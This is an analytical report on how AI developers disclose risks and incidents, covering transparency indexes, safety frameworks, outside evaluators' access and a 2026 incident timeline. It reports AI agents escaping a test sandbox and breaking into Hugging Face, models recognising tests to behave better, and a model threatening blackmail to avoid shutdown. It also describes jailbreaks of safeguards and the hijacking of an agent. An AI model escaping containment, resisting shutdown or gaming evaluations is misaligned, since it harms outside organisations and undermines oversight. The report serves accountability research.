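Under the first possibility, a defect is 16 times as likely to cause an accident if the warning about it is withheld. Under the second, withholding makes no difference, and one defect in 2,000 causes an accident either way. In both cases, an inquiry into the five accidents would find a withheld warning in 80% of them. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers need to count the harmless defects, which are seldom recorded. Even under the first possibility, 1,996 of the 2,000 withheld warnings led to no accident, which may explain why sensible people keep withholding them.

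Valves had stuck nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the Three Mile Island accident, and each time the utility avoided disaster without advice from the manufacturer. These events offer a rare look at cases that ended harmlessly, and they suggest why the people who withheld warnings thought silence was safe. But nine events are too few to show how much a warning would have reduced the risk at Three Mile Island.

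Hindsight also biases these histories. After an accident, investigators search the files for a memo that predicted it and usually find one. The same files may hold dozens of equally worried memos about things that never went wrong, and an operator who had received them all might have ignored the one that proved correct.

Near misses are a partial remedy because investigators can compare events that involved the same fault but ended differently. At Davis-Besse in 1977, the incident did not become a disaster because the reactor was at low power and a valve was closed within 20 minutes. Three pilots on the Lion Air aircraft coped with a fault that caused it to crash the next morning, killing everyone on board. Such comparisons help to show which piece of knowledge might have mattered and to whom, though not how often secrecy does harm.

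In most of these cases, the person who needed the information was an operator. The crew at Three Mile Island needed a line of advice from the manufacturer, the staff at Chernobyl needed the designers' reason for a rule, and the MAX pilots needed a description of their own aircraft. Private notices could have told them all of this, so these failures don't by themselves support a public right to technical information. Parents near Chernobyl and the people of Namie needed the government to tell them what to avoid. The FAA's crash estimate was the only technical finding that the public could readily have used.

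But private channels had failed in this case. The warning about the emergency pumps reached the manufacturer, the regulator and the regulator's advisers, and went no further. If the Tennessee Valley Authority's engineer had published his analysis in a trade journal, someone at Three Mile Island might have read it.

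## What AI developers publish and leave out

An official inquiry can demand a company's memos after a nuclear accident or an air crash, but before an accident, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company publishes. For AI developers, this means system cards, safety policies, reports on misuse and, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, filings for investors. Several groups have scored some of these documents against checklists. The scores are good evidence of what the public record lacks, but weaker evidence of what the companies know or do.

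### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, covers the widest range of topics. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products can build on. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, each on its flagship model as of May 2025.

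The index has 100 indicators, and a company gets one point for each indicator on which its public disclosures meet a written standard. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. The standards are fairly specific. Under the old indicators, a company could earn a point for saying its model was capable of "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained into the model.

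The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write their own reports. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled the reports from public sources, with some help from an AI agent. Two people separately scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89% of them. The companies could contest their scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

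Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Much of the gap probably comes from facts that companies first published in those reports. A company may therefore have scored low because it didn't want to spend weeks on a questionnaire, though it may also be more secretive in general.

Every indicator counts equally, so a company gains as much by describing the working conditions of the people who produce its training data as by disclosing major security incidents. The indicators on incidents cover security and misuse, and none is devoted to faults that no attacker caused, like the one in the water company's agent in the first section. A developer could in principle score 100 without publishing any procedure for warning a utility about such a fault.

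A company can also earn a point by saying it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it. This rewards honesty and shows investigators where to ask, but readers can't tell from the score alone that the information is still missing.

### What the 2025 index found

The average score was 41. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Without them, the average would be 30. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46.

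A company's customers can't fully explain how much it discloses. In theory, companies with well-informed customers should disclose more, and a business that builds a product on someone else's model has reason to ask hard questions. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how much each company cares about transparency.

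On average, companies earned only 15% of the available points for what they disclosed about their training data, 25% for how people use their models and 26% for computing power. In a crisis, the missing usage data would matter more than the missing details about training data, which a utility could largely manage without. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model, so a regulator who learned of a fault would have to ask the developer how far the fault might have spread.

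The companies published far more about what their models could do than about what might go wrong. Of the 13 companies, 12 published capability test results, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time of release, and only three published evidence that their safeguards worked. This is roughly the selective disclosure that Milgrom and Dye would expect, since good test results help sell a model and bad ones may help someone sue. The capability results are also hard to interpret, because no company adequately disclosed how far the test material overlapped with the model's training data. A model that has already seen the questions can do well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

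The average score for monitoring after release was 43%, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero. This part of the index is probably the most relevant to emergency planning because it covers ways to report flaws, the disclosure of security and misuse incidents, and cooperation with governments.

### How much of the decline is real

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents the fall as a decline in the companies' transparency, while noting that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged.

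The list of companies had changed too. Of the nine in both editions, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. The other four lost fewer than 10 each. The nine fell by only five or six points on average, and stricter indicators may account for some of that. The rest of the 17-point drop comes from some companies leaving the list and four others, which averaged 21.5, joining it.

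The specific facts that developers have stopped publishing are better evidence of a retreat. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Its system card for GPT-4 described how automated systems and human reviewers caught people who broke its rules, while the card for the later o3 model covered this in much less detail. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs, despite its high overall score, stopped disclosing how much data and computing power it had used.

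Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that submitted a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

An annual index also can't keep up with new model releases. Wan and colleagues published their results in December, seven months after the cutoff date for choosing which models to score. They scored OpenAI on o3, although it had released GPT-5 by then. A utility choosing a supplier that month would have found a careful assessment of the documents for a model it might never use.

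The scores also don't measure whether anyone reads or understands the documents. Most end-users in the survey by Smith and colleagues did not know about system cards.

### Why companies withhold information

The *International AI Safety Report* gives security and trade secrets as the main reasons companies withhold information. In the replies that Wan and colleagues collected, companies applied these reasons to particular facts. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantage and intellectual property.

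Google gave more varied reasons. It argued that details of its training data could help someone poison the data by planting material that makes the model misbehave. It also said that figures for computing power could help competitors and attackers work out its methods, especially when combined with other facts about the model. For environmental effects, it cited the lack of a standard way to measure them.

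The argument about combinations is plausible, because a rival who knows a model's size, its training data and the computing power behind it can infer more than from any one of these facts. The company official in Cohen's example similarly combined public data to reconstruct his own firm's production process.

IBM met the standard for every indicator on data, computing power and other resources, which shows that a company can assemble and publish this information. But IBM has less to lose than a frontier developer when a competitor learns how it built its model. It estimated the cost of that model, Granite, at $10 million, a small fraction of what a state-of-the-art model costs, and nobody regards Granite as the most capable. IBM's openness therefore doesn't show that a frontier developer could publish the same information with as little harm to its business.

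The security argument for withholding information is also stronger for some facts than for others. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cited security when withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think companies can describe these protections in enough detail to earn the point with little or no loss of security. This seems right for a general description, from which customers can learn that protections exist without thieves learning how to defeat them.

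None of these reasons applies well to a plain warning that an agent has started to override its operators. Such a warning contains no training data and gives a competitor little help in building a model.

### Promises to report incidents

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an indicator on how developers report incidents. Its researchers found no public frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

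The researchers also looked for commitments to notify a government when a model crosses a danger threshold. Anthropic had promised to tell a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, the second level in its scale of safeguards. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information with the appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The researchers found no such commitment at OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

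Both promises depend on what a model is capable of. If an ordinary model that had passed its tests began closing valves at water companies, neither promise would require the developer to tell anyone.

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on criminals and state-backed groups that have misused their models. These reports are useful to security staff elsewhere, but they cover misuse of a working product, so a company can publish them without admitting a fault of its own. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Water companies and fire services are not parties to the agreement, and the Institute could not establish how it works in practice.

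Three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, must by law report unlawful content and its misuse to the authorities. These rules are meant to control information and do not directly address catastrophic failures.

A company marked "No information found" may still have a plan. OpenAI told the Institute that it had formal response plans for AI safety incidents, with staff on call and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide, which it had used when GPT-4o became too flattering. Z.ai reported that it could restore an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, had carried out an emergency drill and had a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies. These self-reported survey answers suggest that some developers are better prepared than their public documents indicate, but an internal plan is of limited help to a utility that doesn't know whom to call.

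### Scores for safety frameworks

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and controlling severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the 12 that had been published. They used 65 criteria that SaferAI took from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise the people responsible. Each framework receives a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, with lower marks for language such as "may consider" than for a firm promise.

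Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. But a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a good deal without new ideas.

One criterion concerns sharing information with governments and other companies. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% because they named what kinds of information they would share and with whom. Amazon scored 75% and Google DeepMind 50%. OpenAI's framework was the second best overall but scored 10% on this criterion, because it mentioned working with government and industry but did not specify what information the company would share. Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less.

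G42's result calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. A company with less capable models may also find it easier to make ambitious promises, because it is less likely to have to keep them.

Another criterion relevant to a crisis is how companies escalate and respond to incidents. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere each scored 10% or less.

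Companies can also weaken their promises. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but the August version said only that it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company doesn't explain such a change, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or just become less careful. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally in a new policy published in February 2026. Anthropic's 34% is for the previous version.

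The table puts the three audits side by side for the five developers that appear in all of them.

| Developer | Transparency index, out of 100 | Safety framework | Public commitment to notify a government of a dangerous model, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 34% | Yes |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 41 | 20% | An aim to share information |
| OpenAI | 35 | 33% | None found |
| Meta | 31 | 21% | None found |
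| xAI | 14 | 16% | None found |

OpenAI's framework scores well above Google's, but OpenAI is behind on the other two measures. Rankings can change even between audits of safety practices, depending largely on which documents the auditors count. Stelling and colleagues place Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

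A company may not follow its published framework. xAI had committed to publishing test results, but released Grok 4 without a system card. A company with good internal procedures may also describe them badly. The scoring doesn't measure whether a promised procedure would work, so a company can get credit for a clear danger threshold that is too high to catch a danger in time. Outside evaluators have to test a company's systems or inspect its records to check what it does in practice.

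### What investors hear

Companies have to be more careful in investor filings than in voluntary policies because they can be penalized for misleading statements in the filings. US rules generally require listed companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so an AI incident that seriously affected a company's finances should appear in its filings. But an incident that harms one person may not matter to investors in a trillion-dollar company, so the company may not have to disclose it.

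A filing may also contain only a general warning that AI could harm the business. Such a warning is true whether or not anything has happened, so readers can't tell a company that has had 20 incidents from one that has had none. In Dye's model, this kind of uncertainty protects firms that stay silent.

Investor filings are therefore a poor place to look for early warnings, even if every company follows the rules. They also leave out some of the most important developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when the 2025 index appeared.

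### Models in use before release

System cards usually appear when a company releases a model, but the company's staff may have been using the model for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and published its system card when it announced the model in March 2023. For about seven months, the public had no document about what was probably the world's most capable language model. OpenAI spent much of that time testing the model and making it safer, so the delay had benefits. Google also describes a gradual release process, which may start with internal testing, followed by trusted outside testers and then a small group of users.

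*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report from Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, explains why AI models need attention while companies are using them only internally. Customers, journalists and independent researchers may notice problems in a public model, but they can't use an internal one, even though the developer may give it wide access to company systems and use it to develop the next model. Apollo's researchers worry that a model with harmful aims could influence its successors before anyone noticed, and that a company could gain a great deal of power from systems the rest of society didn't know about. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but neither depends on the company ever selling the model.

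The gap can be permanent. Suppose a developer releases a new model every R months, and its staff start using each one L months before release. If L is smaller than R, public documents describe the company's best model for only a fraction of the time:

(R − L) ÷ R.

If a company releases a model every six months and uses each one internally for two months first, its public documents are up to date two-thirds of the time. With a release every four months and three months of internal use, that falls to a quarter. If internal use lasts as long as the interval between releases, the documents are never up to date. Faster development therefore leaves the public record out of date more of the time, even if the company publishes every system card on the day of release.

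None of the audits can measure this gap well. Seven of the 13 companies earned the transparency index's point for describing the stages of release, but the researchers score a model already on the market. A safety framework may cover internal models without disclosing which ones exist. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose four facts first, including how internal models differ from public ones, and these would fill part of the gap.

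A model that an AI developer uses only internally could still affect a utility that can't buy it. The developer's staff may use the model to write code or produce training data for products the utility does buy, and an agent running inside the company may be able to reach outside systems. Apollo's researchers recommend that companies share key facts about internal deployment with selected outsiders and draw up emergency plans with governments. A regulator with such an arrangement could learn about a dangerous internal model before the developer released it or published a system card.

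## What outside evaluators can learn about a closed system

Outsiders can test some of the claims in a developer's system cards, but how much they learn depends on the access the developer gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out what each kind of access allows. As far as the public knew then, outside evaluators of the leading closed models could only query the models, read the answers and consult a few summary documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators still worked this way in December 2025, although government institutes had begun to get deeper access. Since then, four companies have let outsiders test internal models, and two have agreed to let them work inside the company.

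### Five levels of access

Anyone with an account can test the public product. A single recorded case can show that a failure, such as an agent ignoring an instruction to stop, is possible. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that these tests also show how the system behaves in practice, since testers and customers use the same product. But testers can't rule out a failure this way, and they often can't explain one they find. If the product turns down a request, the tester may not know whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it. Companies can also suspend the accounts of people who probe their products, so CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wants legal protection for outside researchers.

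A programming interface lets a tester's own software send thousands of requests and connect the model to tools. The tester can then estimate how often a fairly common failure occurs, but may easily miss a rare one. Suppose an agent wrongly closes a valve once in every 100,000 commands. The chance that 10,000 test commands reveal nothing is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90.

The tester would need about 300,000 commands to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Yet if a thousand utilities each gave the agent 100 commands a day, one of them would suffer the failure on a typical day. The calculation also assumes that test commands resemble real ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is hard to learn much about a model outside the specific settings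 of a test.

Casper and colleagues warn that a developer that can read the test questions might train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

Evaluators can find out what a model is able to do by testing a version with its safeguards removed. If a public model declines to help with an attack on a pump controller, it may lack the ability, or its safeguards may be blocking the request. The difference matters if someone steals the model or gets round the refusals. This test doesn't show how likely that is, so evaluators also need the version with its safeguards on. The tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber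 tests, some of which use lowered safeguards to measure capability.

Evaluators can search for failures much more efficiently when they have access to a model's weights and internals. They can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use that to find inputs that make the model fail. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. Sometimes they can find evidence that a failure is unlikely, which is hard to get from queries alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by matching their politics. If nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to their politics. But methods for reading internal activity are still imperfect, and evaluators can't learn from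 the weights which controls a utility has connected to the model.

Evaluators can establish from company documents and staff whether a developer knew about a fault, whether it followed its own safety policy and which test results it left out of the system card. But they can't establish from documents how the model will behave in the future, and a company may withhold some documents or word them carefully. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the researchers think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

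### Findings that depended on privileged access

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release under voluntary agreements. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

OpenAI has described one such collaboration. In 2025, CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, to learn how the system was built. Its staff then found two new security flaws in the released version. When they combined these with a trick for hijacking the agent, they could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. An outsider might eventually have found the same flaws, but would have started without knowing how the system was built.

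The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week from May 2025, with access to non-public tools, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). In December 2025, the institute reported that its experts had bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested. This took them about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. An ordinary user who tried for an afternoon and failed might have concluded that the second model was secure.

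Governments also have knowledge that AI companies and the public lack. CSET notes that the US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and that CAISI and the national laboratories use classified data to assess chemical and biological risks. A weapons scientist can tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct or only sounds right, which a civilian couldn't do.

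In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, test models used only internally, read their chains of thought and examine non-public evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside a company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its public report. This kind of access gives outsiders some of the information that system cards don't provide before a model's release.

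Outsiders who can read a company's own arguments can make informed objections to them. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and found the redactions in the public version justified on balance. METR (2026) also saw the unredacted version of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6. But METR did not think Anthropic's report on AI systems doing AI research adequately supported its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises a survey Anthropic had cited as evidence, partly for its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The review covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and explicitly leaves out the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, so it does not assess Anthropic's best model.

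### Passing a test without being safe

A model may behave well because it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous ability or habit could go unnoticed before release. Running more queries doesn't solve this if the model recognises those as tests too. Access to the model's internals can help. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognising a test, and in some cases the model misbehaved more often. Outsiders with only a programming interface couldn't have run that experiment.

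Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A 2025 report by the UK institute, described in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, criticised studies of deceptive behaviour for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In one well-known experiment, a Claude model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had deliberately closed off its other options. The experiment shows that the model can make a threat in such a situation, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary work.

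Results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They found that most assessments covered a single point in time, and that companies often updated systems without giving evaluators access to the new versions. A fire service that received a sound evaluation in March would need to know in June whether it still applied. An expiry date, or a list of changes that would invalidate the findings, would make an evaluation much more useful for emergency planning.

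### Structured access

Toby Shevlane popularised the term "structured access" for arrangements in which developers let people use or study an AI system without giving them a copy. The public product is a simple case. Casper and colleagues describe more ambitious versions for evaluators. In one, evaluators can run almost any analysis on the weights through an interface but can't download them. In another, evaluators develop their tests on a mock model, and the company then runs those tests on the real one.

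Neither is completely safe, because someone may be able to reconstruct part of the model from a series of apparently harmless results. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request. They also propose secure rooms on the company's premises, and cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Evaluators can work more freely in a secure room than through an interface, but they may remember trade secrets when they leave.

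### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

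Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted text. Evaluators with a lower tier of access need approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

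METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. Excluding customer data protects privacy, but an embedded evaluator who wanted to know whether a fault at one utility was affecting others would have to rely on Anthropic's incident records.

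OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but doesn't think the terms give them employee-level access.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
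| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the companies have yet to agree the scope of a second assessment |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models in internal use only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

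None of the four is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing unverified claims, but it also weakens one of the main advantages of being on site.

Evaluators also need staff to feel free to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs may be less candid when an evaluator next asks about a near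 miss.

Money is another threat to independence. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. One product of their partnership is built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. This seems a reasonable minimum, because a consultancy with a product to sell has a reason to go easy on the company that supplies the model.

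### The comparison with nuclear inspectors

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, stations full-time inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, recommended that the government place auditors inside AI companies in the same way. NRC rules give the inspectors the same access as regular plant employees and forbid plant staff from announcing the inspectors' arrival. The agency moves inspectors to another site after at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Plant owners pay for much of this through fees to the agency, but they can't choose the inspectors or end the arrangement.

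METR's access at Anthropic resembles the inspectors' access, but METR is in a much weaker position because it is there at Anthropic's invitation and can't order the company to do anything. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to undergo independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, though the developers will still hire their own auditors.

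Resident inspectors can also tell the NRC what is happening at a plant during an emergency, which would have helped the governor's advisers at Three Mile Island. The terms that Reuters reported for METR cover what it may publish, but not whom it should warn in an emergency. A duty to warn a regulator about urgent dangers would bring evaluators closer to the nuclear model, and the regulator could then warn utilities.

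Still, inspectors don't guarantee safety. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had them while acid was eating through its reactor's lid. Nuclear inspectors also work from detailed rules about how a plant should run, whereas Brundage and colleagues describe standards for AI evaluation as nascent. An evaluator working inside an AI company may see something odd in the logs but have no agreed standard for calling it a violation.

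### How much research to open

Even with embedded evaluators, the public still depends on a few people's reports. AI 2040, a set of proposals from 2026, considers going much further, in a future where the United States and China have agreed to slow AI development and need to verify each other's compliance. The table sets out three options, with estimates of how much progress in AI methods would leak to secret projects. AI 2040 calls these figures very rough and says its writers are not security experts.

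| Proposal | What people outside could see | Estimated leakage of methods | Security objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and training runs, but not the weights | 67% | A secret project could copy a new method as soon as someone discovers it |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, with or without redactions | 47% | Researchers who go home can carry methods out in their heads, and someone could hide data in a report |
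| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing; researchers and auditors stay inside the data centre | 14% | It works only if nobody leaves or sends a message, since a person can memorise many methods |

A fourth option is to halt large-scale research, which would leave little to disclose. A project could continue in secret, so the halt would need inspections too.

AI 2040 favors total research transparency. It argues that transparency would let many more people check the evidence for a model's safety, and that without it officials would have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate. Companies would also have less reason to race for better methods, because their competitors would see each discovery immediately. But Bostrom expected openness to make a race closer and to make it harder for developers to delay for safety. The two views are compatible if governments can enforce a limit on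 the pace of development, as AI 2040 assumes. Without such a limit, Bostrom's concern seems more relevant.

To keep the weights from leaking, the plan would cap the data leaving each research centre at about one megabyte a second and publish everything that leaves. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days. The cap gives defenders time, but somebody would still have to notice the stolen weights among the legitimate data.

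CSET's proposal is more moderate, and companies could adopt it now. They would publish how they intend their models to behave, how they manage risks, and who has access to the most powerful capabilities. A government body would handle more sensitive information about capabilities and incidents. This information would be more useful to emergency planners than most research code, provided that the government body passed on what they needed. Even total research transparency might not help with a particular incident, because the plan lets many ordinary uses of AI stay private, and the logs of the water company's agent could be private too.

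### Models with open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets researchers inspect a model, remove its safeguards or train it further without permission, and return to exactly the same version after an accident. But publishing the weights doesn't give researchers access to the company's internal records. DeepSeek, for example, publishes weights yet scored zero for monitoring after release in the 2025 transparency index.

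In a crisis, the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw a faulty version as it could with a closed model, and it may not know who holds copies or how they use them. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models, including tests of what the model can do after someone has retrained it for harm. OpenAI ran such tests before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, and METR reviewed the method. A utility whose agent runs on an open-weight model can keep the agent working when the developer's servers fail, but has to find out about faults and install the repairs itself.

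## How word of the 2026 AI incidents reached those affected

In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into other organisations' systems without their developers intending it. Much of the evidence was in the developers' own logs, so the affected organisations depended on the developers to explain the incidents, and sometimes to tell them that an incident had occurred.

The delay between such an event and public knowledge of it has three parts: the time until the developer detects the event, the time from detection until the affected party is notified (the notification lag), and the time from that notice until public disclosure. Better monitoring shortens the first, and a firm habit of prompt warning shortens the second. A longer third interval may be justified if the victim needs time to repair a flaw before attackers hear of it.

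| Incident | Event | Developer's detection | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | – | Weeks before disclosure, according to unnamed employees | – | Early September, after a Reuters report |
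| Entry into three companies (Google) | May | – | – | September, after press enquiries |
| False homicide tip to police (Anthropic) | July | Late September | – | – |
| 20 incomplete visa applications (Anthropic) | – | Late September | – | – |

A dash means there is no firm date. The Medicare dates are in Australian time. The notice came 83 days after the intrusion, counting both dates in the same time zone. The intrusion fell on 18 June in universal time, so counting from that date to the Australian date of the notice gives 84 days.

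### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data sets that other people publish. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to a sealed environment. The agents found a way out to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July, apparently without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

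OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face breach by accident. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems set off an alarm. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company on 20 July so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the breach, which Willison (2026) calls his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July.

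By these dates, detection took eight or nine days, notifying those affected took at most a day, and publication took one more day. These figures would be very different if an earlier alarm counted as the detection, and OpenAI lists several earlier alarms in the technical report it published on 26 August.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What followed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders of incident response still did not know about the board in early July | About 46 days before the break-in |
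| 27 June | Suspicious scanning of the internal network, which they traced to the cyber test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Agents had taken full control of an internal server | Staff took the server offline and rebuilt it; testing resumed on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 19 July | Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the test and called Hugging Face the next day | 8 days after |

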